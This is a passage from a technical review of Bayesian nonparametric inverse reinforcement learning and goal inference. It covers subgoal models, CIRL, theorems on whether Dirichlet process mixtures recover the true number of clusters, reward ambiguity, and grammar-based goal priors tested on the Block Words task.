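Raising α gave BNIRL 14 more subgoals but did not help it with any bent pipe, because those subgoals were specific to the demonstrated pipe, whereas the constraint "stay centred" carries over to any pipe. For the new method, the number of subgoals rose from two to eight with hardly any effect on success, so success on new pipes does not show which number is right. The result also depends on the features the researchers supplied, which were the distance from the centre line and the clamp's angle to the pipe. The method could not have inferred a constraint on something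 they had left out.

### A goal region shared by several demonstrations

When a person demonstrates a task several times, the hand stops in a slightly different place each time. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) models this variation. Each cluster is a skill, and each skill has a separate subgoal in every demonstration, chosen from the states in that demonstration. The model treats these subgoals as draws from one normal distribution, the skill's subgoal region, so a candidate state is more probable if it lies near the skill's subgoals in the other demonstrations. Each skill also has a normal distribution over features such as contact forces, which helps distinguish free movement from pushing against something.

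This means the tolerance is at least partly inferred. Willibald and Lee's main experiment used three demonstrations, and the hand's pose has six dimensions. Three points can vary in only two directions, so the region's width in the other four comes from the prior.

Their likelihood scores a step by the rest of the demonstration as well as by the step itself. If the demonstrator takes n steps to reach a candidate subgoal and the shortest route takes m, the score is

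γⁿ⁻ᵐ

With γ = 0.9, ten wasted steps reduce the score from 1 to 0.35. A candidate subgoal that the demonstrator has already passed and never reaches again scores 0. The probability of the step under a candidate subgoal rises exponentially with that candidate's score.

Willibald and Lee first tested the model on a simulated robot that approached a box, pushed it off a table, continued forward to a turning point and came back. BNIRL assigned most of the steps to the last state of the demonstration, since each early move, taken alone, was a good move toward it. The new score avoids this because the robot went past that state and had to return. The next table compares the methods on this task and on the real task described below. It shows the percentage of samples with the correct label and an F1 score for segments that overlap the true ones by at least half:

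| Method | Box pushing: samples | Box pushing: segments | Box grasping: samples | Box grasping: segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willibald and Lee | 89.3 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Clustering by features only | 79.5 | 75.0 | – | – |
| Detecting changes in force | 77.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 34.5 |
| Extracting waypoints | 73.0 | 75.0 | 55.6 | 32.1 |
| BNIRL | 41.8 | 0.0 | – | – |

In the real task, a robot arm had to grip a plastic crate with a spring-loaded tool and lock it in place. From the three demonstrations, the model found five skills, which matches the number of phases Willibald and Lee had described. The subgoal regions became smaller as the task went on and the tool needed more precision.

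Two features of the algorithm affect such counts. First, it removes any skill that is missing from one of the demonstrations, so a step that the person performed in only two of three demonstrations cannot be a skill, though it could be under Ranchod's beta process. Second, its printed formula for redrawing a subgoal has a sum of likelihoods where there should be a product, as do the formulas in Michini and How and in Park and colleagues. If Willibald and Lee's program follows the formula, the steps provide very weak evidence about where a subgoal is, and subgoals align across demonstrations mostly because of the prior.

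Skills can differ in more than position. When another robot learned to pick up one object and put it on a second, the model found six skills from a single demonstration. Several had subgoals close together beside the objects and differed only in whether the gripper was open or closed and whether it was holding something, so a model that clustered by position alone would have merged them.

The inferred skills also let the robot detect faults. For each skill, the robot learns which forces to expect at each position of its hand, and it stops when the measured forces stay outside that range for 300 milliseconds. In tests with four kinds of fault, such as a jammed slide or a person pulling the tool away, it detected every fault and raised no false alarms. Without the division into skills, the same detector missed every fault of two kinds and raised a false alarm in every successful run. This is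 good evidence that dividing the task is useful, although the researchers held back only 30% of 62 recorded runs for testing, so there were few runs of each kind.

When the robot detects unexpected forces and does not recognize the fault, it asks a person to show it how to recover, and it adds the demonstrated skills to its plan. The robot therefore gains new goals by detecting a fault and asking for help, and the restaurant rule only helps to divide up the new demonstration afterwards.

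### One goal per demonstration, without clusters

If the observer only needs to know what one demonstrator wants, it can skip the clustering. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, describe an agent that watches a single demonstration, infers one goal state from it, and then goes there itself without further training. Their method, CIRL, treats the goal as a continuous variable with a posterior of its own:

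P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(total reward of τ under g) / Z(g)

Here τ is the demonstration. Z(g) is the partition function, the average of exp(total reward) over the trajectories that would occur if nobody were steering. It corrects for how easy a goal is to reach. Suppose a demonstration earns a total reward of 2 under goal A, in the middle of a room, and the same under goal B, in a corner. If half of all unguided trajectories earn 2 under A and the rest earn 0, Z(A) is about 4.2. If only one in a hundred earns 2 under B and the rest earn 0, Z(B) is about 1.06. With equal priors, the demonstrator is then about four times as likely to want B, since people often pass through the middle of a room on the way to somewhere else. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier family of methods, which leaves out Z(g), can infer the wrong goal no matter how good the demonstration is.

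Because Z(g) is hard to compute, one approach trains a neural network to output the posterior directly. The agent first practises alone, setting itself goals and trying to reach them, with a preference for states it has rarely visited. Each attempt gives the network a training example that pairs a trajectory with its goal. At test time, the network infers a goal from a new demonstration in one pass, without running a sampler or relying on H to produce a suitable goal by chance.

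The method has no α and never counts goals, so it needs no tolerance for deciding when two goals are the same. If ten people reach for the same cup, it produces ten separate posteriors and does not use one reach to sharpen the estimate from another. A user would have to cluster the posteriors to count the cups, and that would require a tolerance. The model also allows only one goal state per trajectory, so it cannot represent a demonstration with several subgoals. Wantlin and colleagues suggest that tasks such as cooking could use a richer description of the state, natural language, or several subgoals.

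CIRL reportedly imitated better than earlier methods of its kind, including on tasks whose rewards were not tied to a goal state. The agent's practice limits which goals the network can learn to recognise, so the difficulty of drawing a fitting goal from H becomes a problem of exploration. If the agent never got the gripper around the cup while practising, the network saw no examples of that goal.

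## Whether the inferred number of goals is the true number

Several of the models discussed so far found more goals than the demonstrators had. For example, Choi and Kim's model split one Mario player between two clusters. Too little data may be one reason, but more data do not remove the extra clusters from Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α.

An inferred number of goals can be wrong only if there is a true number to compare it with. Suppose every driver in a town is heading for one of exactly three destinations. Statisticians call these destinations the components of the population, and they call the groups that a model forms among the recorded journeys clusters. The model is consistent if the posterior probability of three clusters approaches 1 as more journeys are recorded.

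### Extra clusters that more data do not remove

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that most standard Dirichlet process mixtures are inconsistent for the number of components. If α is fixed and the data come from a finite number of components, the posterior probability of the true number does not converge to 1 as the data grow. Biologists had already been using such counts. One program estimates the number of distinct populations in genetic samples this way, and researchers have applied it to organisms including avocados and geckos.

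The theorem has two conditions. The first concerns only the prior on groupings, and the restaurant rule satisfies it for every positive α. The second concerns the data and the likelihood. For any division of the observations into the true number of clusters, moving one observation into its own cluster must reduce the likelihood by at most a fixed factor, and this must hold for a fraction of the observations that does not shrink to zero as the data grow. Normal distributions with the usual conjugate priors satisfy this condition, as do essentially all likelihoods over discrete outcomes if the base distribution is continuous. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the theorem under the same two kinds of condition.

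Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, considered data drawn from one normal distribution whose variance the model is given. With α = 1, an elementary argument shows that the posterior probability of a single cluster cannot stay above 74% as the data grow, and a longer one shows that it falls to zero.

Miller and Harrison do not consider this error in the number of goals a defect of the Dirichlet process, which assumes infinitely many components. That assumption is reasonable if a town keeps gaining new destinations. In many cases, the model's estimate of the overall distribution of the data also converges to the truth, because surplus components with tiny shares hardly affect it. An observer can therefore forecast behaviour well while inferring the wrong number of goals.

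### One journey in a hundred

Miller and Harrison trace the mismatch between the inferred and true numbers of clusters to the sizes of the clusters under the restaurant rule. Given that there are two clusters, the rule favours one large cluster and one very small one. The expected number of clusters also grows with the data, but they do not trace the mismatch to this growth, although it looks like the cause.

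With 100 observations and α = 1, the prior probability that all of them share a cluster is 99!/100!, or 1/100. The probability that one particular observation is alone and the other 99 share a cluster is 98!/100!, or 1/9,900. Any of the 100 observations could be the one alone, so these groupings have a total probability of 1/99, which is 100/99 times the probability of the single cluster. For n observations the ratio is n/(n − 1), which never falls below 1. For other values of α, it is multiplied by α.

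The likelihood does not correct this in the long run. If an observation leaves the shared cluster, the model no longer scores it under the shared goal g but under a goal averaged over the base distribution H. Write m(x) for that average likelihood. Once there are enough data to determine g, the posterior odds of one observation sitting alone, against a single cluster, are close to

α/(n − 1) × Σ m(xⱼ) / p(xⱼ | g)

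where the sum runs over the observations. If the observations really come from g, the expected value of each ratio is the sum of p(x | g) × m(x)/p(x | g) over all possible x. The p(x | g) terms cancel and leave the sum of m(x), which is 1. The expected odds are therefore αn/(n − 1), the same as the prior odds, whatever the base distribution.

In a particular data set, the odds can be far from this average. Suppose that everyone in the recordings wants to reach the station, and that 99.9% of them get there while the rest end up elsewhere by mistake. A traveller with a goal drawn from H would end up at the station 2% of the time. If all 100 recorded journeys end at the station, the odds that one of them had a different goal are only about 2%. About one data set in ten contains a journey that ends elsewhere. That journey is 980 times as probable under a new goal drawn from H as under the station,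 so with α = 1 the odds that it has its own goal are about 10 to 1.

A vaguer base distribution makes ordinary journeys less likely to get their own goals and stray journeys more likely to. The extra goals in a large collection of demonstrations will therefore mostly come from the demonstrators' rare mistakes.

Groupings that set apart a single observation contribute only the first term of a series. Those that set apart two observations add about half as much, those that set apart three add a third as much, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This is why the probability of one cluster goes to zero in Miller and Harrison's normal example. The probability falls slowly, because the series reaches 5 after 83 terms and 10 only after more than 12,000. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Yang and colleagues have shown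 that the posterior number of clusters diverges when the base distribution is uniform or normal.

Researchers often delete very small clusters to deal with the problem. Miller and Harrison say that this may give a consistent estimate, but that nobody has proved it. Deleting small clusters also works poorly for goal inference, because the first demonstration of a new goal forms a cluster of one.

### A prior on α

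Most researchers who use Dirichlet process mixtures infer α instead of fixing it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can make the model consistent. Data that keep falling into a few clusters are evidence for a small α, so the posterior for α shrinks toward zero.

Their main theorem has conditions on the prior and on the data:

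- The prior on α must have a density that behaves like a power of α near zero, and its higher moments must not grow too fast.
- All components must have the same shape, and each must produce observations only within an interval of fixed length.
- The centres of the true components must be farther apart than that length, so that no observation could have come from two of them.

They also showed that the model with a fixed α remains inconsistent under these conditions, so consistency depends on the prior on α. They proved two special cases separately, one with a uniform distribution and one with normal components and identical observations.

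The limit on the moments can be strict. A gamma prior on α meets it only if its rate is high enough, at least 38 in the uniform case, so an exponential prior would need a mean of 1/38 or less. A uniform prior on any interval starting at zero meets it. The limit is a sufficient condition, so priors that don't meet it may also work.

The improvement is slow as observations accumulate. If α has an exponential prior with mean 1 and all observations share one cluster, the expected value of α is 0.17 after 100 observations and 0.07 after a million. The prior odds of two clusters against one hardly change, from 0.90 for 100 observations to 0.95 for a million, because the odds also include groupings with larger second clusters. Whether the posterior settles on one cluster depends on how heavily the likelihood penalises those larger splits. Ascolani and colleagues could bound this penalty for components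 confined to an interval, but not for mixtures in general.

### A prior on the number of goals

The more direct remedy is to put a prior on the number of components. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, draw a number K from any distribution over the positive integers, then draw K shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ and K goals from H. They showed that this model has its own restaurant rule. An observation joins a cluster of size c with probability proportional to c + γ, and it starts a new one with probability proportional to

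γ × Vₙ(t + 1) / Vₙ(t)

where n counts the observations including the new one, t is the number of clusters so far, and Vₙ(t) is a number that the modeller computes once from the prior on K. Most samplers for Dirichlet process mixtures need only these two changes.

With γ = 1, all pairs of sizes for two clusters are equally probable, so the prior doesn't favor tiny clusters. The table shows the total prior weight of the groupings that put one observation in its own cluster and the rest in another, relative to the weight of a single cluster. The last row uses γ = 1 and the prior from Miller and Harrison's simulations, which makes each value of K 0.9 times as probable as the one before.

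| Prior | 100 observations | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dirichlet process, exponential prior on α | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Prior on the number of components | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

This model is consistent for almost all values of the components' parameters if the prior gives every positive integer some probability, the likelihood is correct, and the mixture is identifiable. Identifiable means that two different mixtures never predict exactly the same data.

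Miller and Harrison compared the two approaches on data from three overlapping normal distributions, with up to 1,000 observations and five data sets of each size. The new model settled on three clusters, while the Dirichlet process mixture, with the exponential prior on α, kept producing small extra ones. This does not contradict Ascolani and colleagues, because their conditions exclude overlapping normal distributions.

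A consistent estimate of the count can still be imprecise in a small sample. For a standard data set of 82 galaxy speeds, the model gave five and six components a probability of 19% each, and four, seven and eight components more than 10% each.

An observer using the new prior is also slower to recognise a new goal. After 99 demonstrations with the same goal, the prior in the table's last row gives the next demonstration a 0.02% chance of having a new goal, compared with 1% under the Dirichlet process with α = 1. An observer who wants the right count in the long run therefore needs about 50 times as much evidence to recognise the first demonstration with a different goal.

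Some theory also supports setting a generous limit on the number of components, as Choi and Kim did for expectation-maximisation. According to the review *Bayesian cluster analysis*, when a finite mixture has too many components, the surplus ones empty as data accumulate. The proofs again assume that the likelihood is correct.

### When the likelihood is wrong

A mixture model with a prior on the number of components is consistent for that number when the likelihood is right. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) shows that if the components' true shape differs at all from the assumed one, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to zero as the data grow. The model keeps adding components to approximate the true shape.

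Their theorem has three main conditions. First, the true distribution must not be a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures must be able to approximate it arbitrarily closely. Second, the mixtures must be identifiable. Third, components with similar parameters must have similar distributions, and as the parameters become extreme, the distributions must become arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily concentrated. Normal distributions with unknown means and variances satisfy the last two conditions.

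In one simulation, 99% of the data came from two normal distributions and 1% from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The inferred number of components still grew with the amount of data. In gene measurements from about 3,000 mouse brain cells, the inferred number of cell types matched the accepted number when the model was fitted to 100 cells, and grew when it was fitted to more.

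If the modeller sets an upper limit on the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates at that limit. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the number of components also diverges in Dirichlet process mixtures, and Ascolani and colleagues expect their own result to fail if the likelihood is slightly wrong.

### Do the theorems apply to softmax demonstrations?

None of these papers discusses reward functions, so each theorem has to be checked against the softmax likelihood.

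The inconsistency theorem carries over to Choi and Kim's model if α is fixed and the trajectories have a fixed length. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many possible trajectories. The softmax rule gives every available action some probability, so each trajectory that the dynamics allow is possible under every reward function. Miller and Harrison show that these two facts are enough for inconsistency when the base distribution is continuous, as it is for normally distributed reward weights. The bound holds even if the demonstrations are not independent, so the same reasoning also applies to models that cluster single steps. The theorem as stated does not cover Michini and How's subgoals or the warehouse item lists, because they come from finite sets.

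No one has shown that the result of Ascolani and colleagues carries over. It requires components that never produce the same observation, and under the softmax rule all reward functions can produce the same trajectories. Their special case with normal components does not help either, because it assumes that every observation is identical. Putting a prior on α is still sensible, but no published theorem in this group guarantees that it gives the right number of reward functions.

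The consistency of the model with a prior on K carries over only partly, because softmax mixtures over a finite set of M trajectories are not fully identifiable. Each reward function predicts a list of M probabilities, and any M + 1 such lists are linearly dependent, so two different mixtures of those reward functions make the same predictions. Four actions and 20 steps give about a trillion action sequences, so this argument needs about a trillion reward functions. Identifiability may fail with far fewer, as it did for the short rankings that Zhang studied, and these papers do not work out the number for trajectories.

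The divergence theorem of Cai and colleagues does not apply as it stands. With M possible trajectories, M reward functions can reproduce the predictions of any larger mixture, so the inferred number of goals does not have to grow forever. But if M is a trillion, the number could still keep rising for as long as anyone collected data.

The theorems apply most directly to models of goals in continuous space that assume normally distributed errors. In these models, the inferred number of goals depends on the size of the error, but inferring that size does not solve the problem if real errors are not normal.

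The theorems do not cover Ranchod's beta process, or priors that depend on the order of the observations or the distances between them, such as the one Šošić and colleagues used.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Goals raise a difficulty that cell types do not. Two reward functions can differ and still produce exactly the same behaviour. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

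R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new Q-value of every action in state s is the old one minus Φ(s). This change is the same for all actions, so it cancels in the softmax rule. One traveller might get a single large reward at the station, while another gets a small reward for each street that brings the station closer and a loss for turning back. If their reward functions are related in this way, no demonstration in that world can distinguish them.

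The inferred number of goals can be too high because two clusters may have different reward functions but the same policy, like those that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues obtained with expectation-maximisation. The modeller can merge clusters whose policies agree, but two inferred policies are rarely identical, so the modeller must choose a threshold for how similar they must be, and the number of goals then depends on that threshold.

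The inferred number of goals can also be too low. On a dry day, a walker who avoids puddles and one who ignores them take the same route, so demonstrations from dry days alone give no evidence of two reward functions. The walkers still want different things, and they will behave differently when it rains. To count reward functions, an observer needs demonstrations in situations where their differences affect behaviour.

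### Goals invented to explain mistakes

An error in the model of rationality has the effect that Cai and colleagues describe. Suppose two people drive to the same office, and each chooses between a good road and a bad one on 100 mornings. One takes the good road 95 times, and the other, who pays less attention, takes it 60 times. If we assume β = 1 for both, the first driver's choices imply that the good road is worth 2.9 points more than the bad one, and the second driver's imply that it is worth only 0.4 more.

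Both drivers want to reach the office and differ only in how carefully they drive. A single reward function has to compromise on a difference of 1.2, and the recorded choices are almost 300 million times as probable under two separate reward functions as under the compromise. For two people and α = 1, the restaurant rule gives even odds between one cluster and two, so the model will infer two goals.

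Only the product of β and the reward matters, so the modeller can correct this error by fixing the size of the reward and giving each person their own β. The two drivers can then share a cluster. Other errors are harder to correct. If a driver believes that an old road is faster than it is, every trip along it is a detour relative to the planner's route, and a subgoal model can explain the detour with a destination on the old road. More trips strengthen this explanation because the driver repeats the mistake.

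The inferred number of goals is conditional on the model's assumption about how the demonstrators choose actions, as it was when Michini varied β in his car experiment.

### A recent test on a small grid

Katupilla and Lakshminath tested whether a sampler of this kind recovers a known number of reward functions. They used a 10×10 grid with coloured objects, where the reward at each square depended on the colours of the two nearest objects. One type of demonstrator liked red and avoided blue, and the other did the opposite. Each type supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps.

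They ran the sampler for 300 sweeps at each of five values of α. The table also gives the number of clusters expected from the restaurant rule alone. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with the true grouping. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings.

| α | Expected from the prior alone | Clusters found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.46 |
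| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.55 |

The inferred count hardly depended on α in the shorter runs, but it was wrong, since the true number was two. After 500 sweeps with α = 5, the sampler found two clusters and grouped every trajectory correctly. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the shorter runs had stopped in an intermediate state. A count can therefore be stable across values of α because several runs got stuck in the same state, rather than because the data determine it.

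The text reports that the sampler found the correct two clusters within about 250 sweeps, but the table shows three clusters at 300 sweeps with the same settings. The table comes from a single random seed, and the reported perfect grouping is from the end of one run, so neither gives a posterior probability for the number of goals.

The inferred rewards were poor even when the grouping was perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled each weight vector to length 1 and measured its distance from the true one. The average distance was 1.36, compared with 1.19 for a baseline that fitted one reward function to everybody. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so the directions of the inferred weights were almost unrelated to those of the true ones. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the sampler accurately recovered the weights that mattered.

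Reward ambiguity explains part of the error. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the demonstrations carried no information about the weight on blue. If the true weights on red and blue were equal in size, a method that recovered the red weight and set all the others to zero would still have an error of 0.77. The rest of the error must have another cause, possibly too few sweeps.

With a third type of demonstrator, who liked black and avoided green, the agreement was 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath then searched 20 random grids and found one with red, blue and black objects, on which the agreement was 0.48. They write that the sampler correctly identified three clusters "in all runs", which contradicts their report that on the second grid it found three only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two of them. They attribute the merging to overlap between the trajectories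 of the demonstrators who liked blue and those who liked black.

The program divided the trajectories among several processors and treated two clusters as the same only if their weights agreed to within one part in a million. The processors updated the weights separately, so copies of the same cluster ended up with different weights. With 16 processors, the program reported 16 to 18 clusters for 20 trajectories from two types of demonstrator.

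## Goals nobody has pursued before: grammars, programs and the Block Words experiment

A Dirichlet process puts no limit on the number of goals in use, but the base distribution H, which the modeller supplies, determines which goals are possible. The warehouse model could open a new cluster for every path, but each cluster's goal was one of the same 63 lists of items. Conversely, Ramachandran and Amir allowed infinitely many reward functions but assumed that the demonstrations came from only one.

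It is easy to give H infinitely many goals. Suppose a goal is a list of items, generated by adding one item at a time and tossing a coin after each to decide whether to stop. Lists of one item get half the probability, lists of two get a quarter, and so on, so every finite list has some probability. It is harder to make H favour goals that people are likely to have, and to find the right goal among so many.

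### New goals are independent of old ones

Whenever the restaurant rule opens a new cluster, the model draws that cluster's goal from H independently of the existing goals. Suppose an observer watches someone make hot drinks. There are five bases, including tea and coffee, and four additions, including milk and lemon, and H gives each of the 20 combinations the same probability. With α = 1, after one demonstration of tea with milk, coffee with milk and coffee with lemon each have a 2.5% probability of being demonstrated next. If the person then puts milk in the other three bases, the two coffees are still equally probable.

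A modeller could add an unknown to H, such as how often the person takes milk, and infer it from the demonstrations, but this works only for regularities the modeller has thought of. The models below instead learn which parts of goals recur.

### Reward features built from a vocabulary

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward function out of logical combinations. The modeller supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no properties, called atomic features, such as "less than three squares from a red object". A composite feature joins several of these with "and", and may negate some of them. The reward is a weighted sum of K composite features:

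R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_K φ_K(s)

Here φₖ(s) is 1 if state s meets every condition in composite feature k, and 0 otherwise. A single composite feature can therefore represent "fast and near a police car".

The prior on the combinations is the Indian buffet process, which Ranchod and colleagues later used for skills. Here the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. An atomic feature has a one-half probability of being negated in each composite feature it joins. Each atomic feature also has a switch that can remove it from the whole reward function, and the prior on these switches favours using few atomic features.

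Because the customers are atomic features, the expected number of composite features grows with the vocabulary, not with the number of demonstrations. With α = 1 and every switch on, the prior expectation is 3.5 composite features for a vocabulary of 18 and 5.4 for a vocabulary of 128. Each atomic feature can be present, negated or absent, so M of them make at most 3ᴹ distinct combinations, or about 387 million for M = 18. K is unbounded only because the prior allows duplicates.

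The switches partly solve the independence problem. If milk matters to how someone likes tea, its switch must be on, so it is more likely to appear in a composite feature about coffee. However, the coin and the weights are drawn independently for each composite feature, so the prior does not carry over whether the person wants or avoids milk.

Choi and Kim tested the model on a 32×32 grid with coloured objects. The demonstrator's reward was 1 close to objects of both colours 1 and 2, −2 close to colour 1 but not colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The model learned four composite features:

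| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within nine squares of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within nine squares of colour 3 | 0.51 |

The first two rows match the true reward function, and the other two refer to a colour that had no effect on it. The penalty is 2.2 times the bonus when an object of colour 3 is nearby, which is close to the true ratio of 2, but only 1.3 times the bonus when there is none. FIRL, an earlier method that also builds conjunctions, produced 21 features.

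The learned rewards also led to better behaviour than FIRL's. They did about as well as the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues when the demonstrator always acted optimally, and better when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. On a simulated highway, the Gaussian process method did slightly better, but its reward function is harder to read because it contains no explicit list of conditions.

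Choi and Kim then used GPS recordings of 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The model knew each trip's destination and learned what kinds of road and turn the drivers preferred:

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
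| Composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The comparison with Bayesian IRL best isolates the effect of the composite features, because both methods use the softmax likelihood. The gain on routes was 1.8 percentage points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7, which is weak evidence that feature combinations matter to taxi drivers. Hard left turns had the largest penalty. The experiment examined how drivers reach a known destination, so it did not test whether the model could infer a new one.

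### Grammars that store what they build

A grammar can build goals from parts. In a grammar for hot drinks, one rule could define a drink as a base plus an addition, and others could list the options for each. In an ordinary probabilistic grammar, every choice is independent of earlier ones, so the grammar has the same fault as a fixed H.

*Adaptor Grammars* (Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater, 2006) gives each kind of structure its own restaurant. For each drink, the restaurant rule decides whether the grammar reuses a stored drink or builds a new one. To build a new drink, the grammar chooses a base and an addition, each by the same rule from its own restaurant, so it can combine an old addition with a new base. (The full version uses the more general Pitman–Yor process.) In the paper's example, a grammar that has built the word "walking" can reuse its ending to build "jumping" and its stem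 to build "walked".

The restaurants for parts count a part only when the grammar builds a new whole. If someone makes tea with milk 50 times and the grammar reuses the stored drink each time after the first, milk is counted only once, and a newly built drink contains milk with probability 62.5%. If the person makes three different drinks with milk, the probability rises to 81%. This is sensible because adding milk to several drinks is better evidence about a new drink than adding it often to one.

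O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Fragment Grammars*, extended this to unfinished structures. When the grammar builds a drink, it decides separately for the base and the addition whether to store the choice or leave a gap. It can therefore store "tea with milk", "tea with any addition", "any base with milk" or the bare pattern. Reusing "any base with milk" fixes the milk and draws a base afresh. The table shows the probabilities for the next drink after a single tea with milk, with α = 1 in every restaurant and a fair coin for each decision to store:

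| Next drink | Dirichlet process | Adaptor grammar | Fragment grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea with milk | 52.5% | 68.8% | 51.3% |
| Tea with lemon | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Coffee with milk | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| Coffee with lemon | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Under both grammars, coffee with milk is at least five times as probable as coffee with lemon, although the observer has never seen coffee. The fragment grammar gives more probability to drinks that share one part with the tea.

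The fragment the model favours depends on which choices recur. If the person always makes the same drink, storing it whole lets the grammar make one choice instead of three. If the person makes tea, coffee and cocoa, all with milk, "any base with milk" explains the pattern with fewer stored structures. O'Donnell and colleagues' version also learns how often to leave each gap open, so it could learn that people tend to vary the base and keep the addition the same.

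A grammar can also generate infinitely many goals. For example, a rule that allows any number of additions to a drink creates infinitely many drinks. Johnson and colleagues avoid storing structures that can contain others of their own kind, because storing them complicates inference. Their grammars would therefore not store a job that includes a smaller job of the same type.

The evidence for these grammars comes from language. Johnson and colleagues applied an adaptor grammar to 170,015 verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it correctly split 70% of the 116,129 they evaluated into stem and ending. One mistake was splitting "eased" into "eas" and "ed", which also lets it build "easing". The parts that make a grammar economical are not always ones a person would recognise, and the same could happen with goals. *Evaluating Models of Computation and Storage in Human Sentence Processing*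 (Luong, O'Donnell and Goodman, 2015) found that fragment grammars explained people's reading times better than models that rely only on stored structures or only on rules.

Goals, unlike words, can't be observed directly. In both kinds of language study, the researchers could see the words and had to infer only their structure, but an observer of behaviour also has to infer which drink someone is making from their movements around a kitchen. If the observer mistakes tea with lemon for tea with milk, the grammar stores a part that the person never used, and later inferences will favour it.

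### Guessing a word from a stack of blocks

A good prior over an enormous space of goals helps an observer only if they can find the right goal in it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a task called Block Words to study how people do this. Participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks into a tower and tried to guess the word it was spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell, and participants had no list of candidates.

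The animation paused several times, and participants could add or remove guesses. Each of the 100 participants saw eight of the 16 scenarios and earned a bonus for including the right word. The bonus shrank as the number of guesses grew. The researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n.

There were four kinds of scenario. In the first, completing the letters already stacked was enough to infer the word. In the second, that strategy suggested words that the agent's later actions ruled out. For example, if the agent has stacked I on N on K, "pink" is an obvious guess, but it becomes unlikely if the agent then puts T on top of P, because it would have to take the T off again to use the P. The third kind started with moves that misleadingly looked like the beginning of a word, and the fourth used long or uncommon words, such as "chump".

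### Proposing words and checking them

The model combines a source of guesses with inverse planning. After each action, it proceeds as follows:

1. It proposes N words by completing a partial word on the table, usually the most recent stack. A model of which letters tend to follow each other supplies the completions.
2. It plans for each new word and gives it a weight of P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g), where P(g) is the word's prior probability and Q(g) is the probability of proposing it.
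3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest action under that word.
4. It draws N guesses from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

Dividing by Q(g) corrects for proposing some words more often than the prior would. A sampler that proposes robot goals near where a reach ended needs the same correction.

The model assumes that the agent plans with limited search at each step and chooses actions by the softmax rule with β = 1. If each move has a reward of −1, an action that adds four moves to the shortest route is 55 times less probable than the best action. The warehouse model gives such detours a much lower probability than this one does.

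Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this model with exact Bayesian inference over every English word that the blocks could spell, which meant between 145 and 807 words per scenario. They also tested the proposals alone, without any planning. The table shows the results with the faster of two planning methods, with times measured on a laptop:

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation |
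|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 15.3% | 0 |
| Proposals and planning, N = 2 | 0.08 | 17.7% | 21.8 points |
| Proposals and planning, N = 10 | 0.26 | 17.8% | 9.5 points |
| Proposals and planning, N = 50 | 0.95 | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Proposals only, N = 50 | 0.003 | 14.6% | 3.5 points |

With N = 2, the sampling model ran about 90 times as fast as exact inference, but its answers varied greatly between runs. With a more thorough planner, it reached 20.4% in about two seconds per action, while exact inference reached 18.6% in 38 seconds.

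Oddly, the approximation was more accurate than the calculation it approximates. This may be partly because the accuracy measure can reward overconfidence. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an observer who reports those probabilities gives the true word 52% on average, while one who always assigns 100% to the likelier word gives it 60%. The proposals may also capture something true about the agent that the planning model leaves out. Either way, the table is stronger evidence for the method's speed than for its accuracy.

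### Did people guess in the same way?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the models with people using intersection over union, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each word, divided by the sum of the larger ones. They avoided the usual correlation because it makes two sets of answers look similar when both contain many zeros, a weakness that also affected the pooled correlation in the warehouse experiment.

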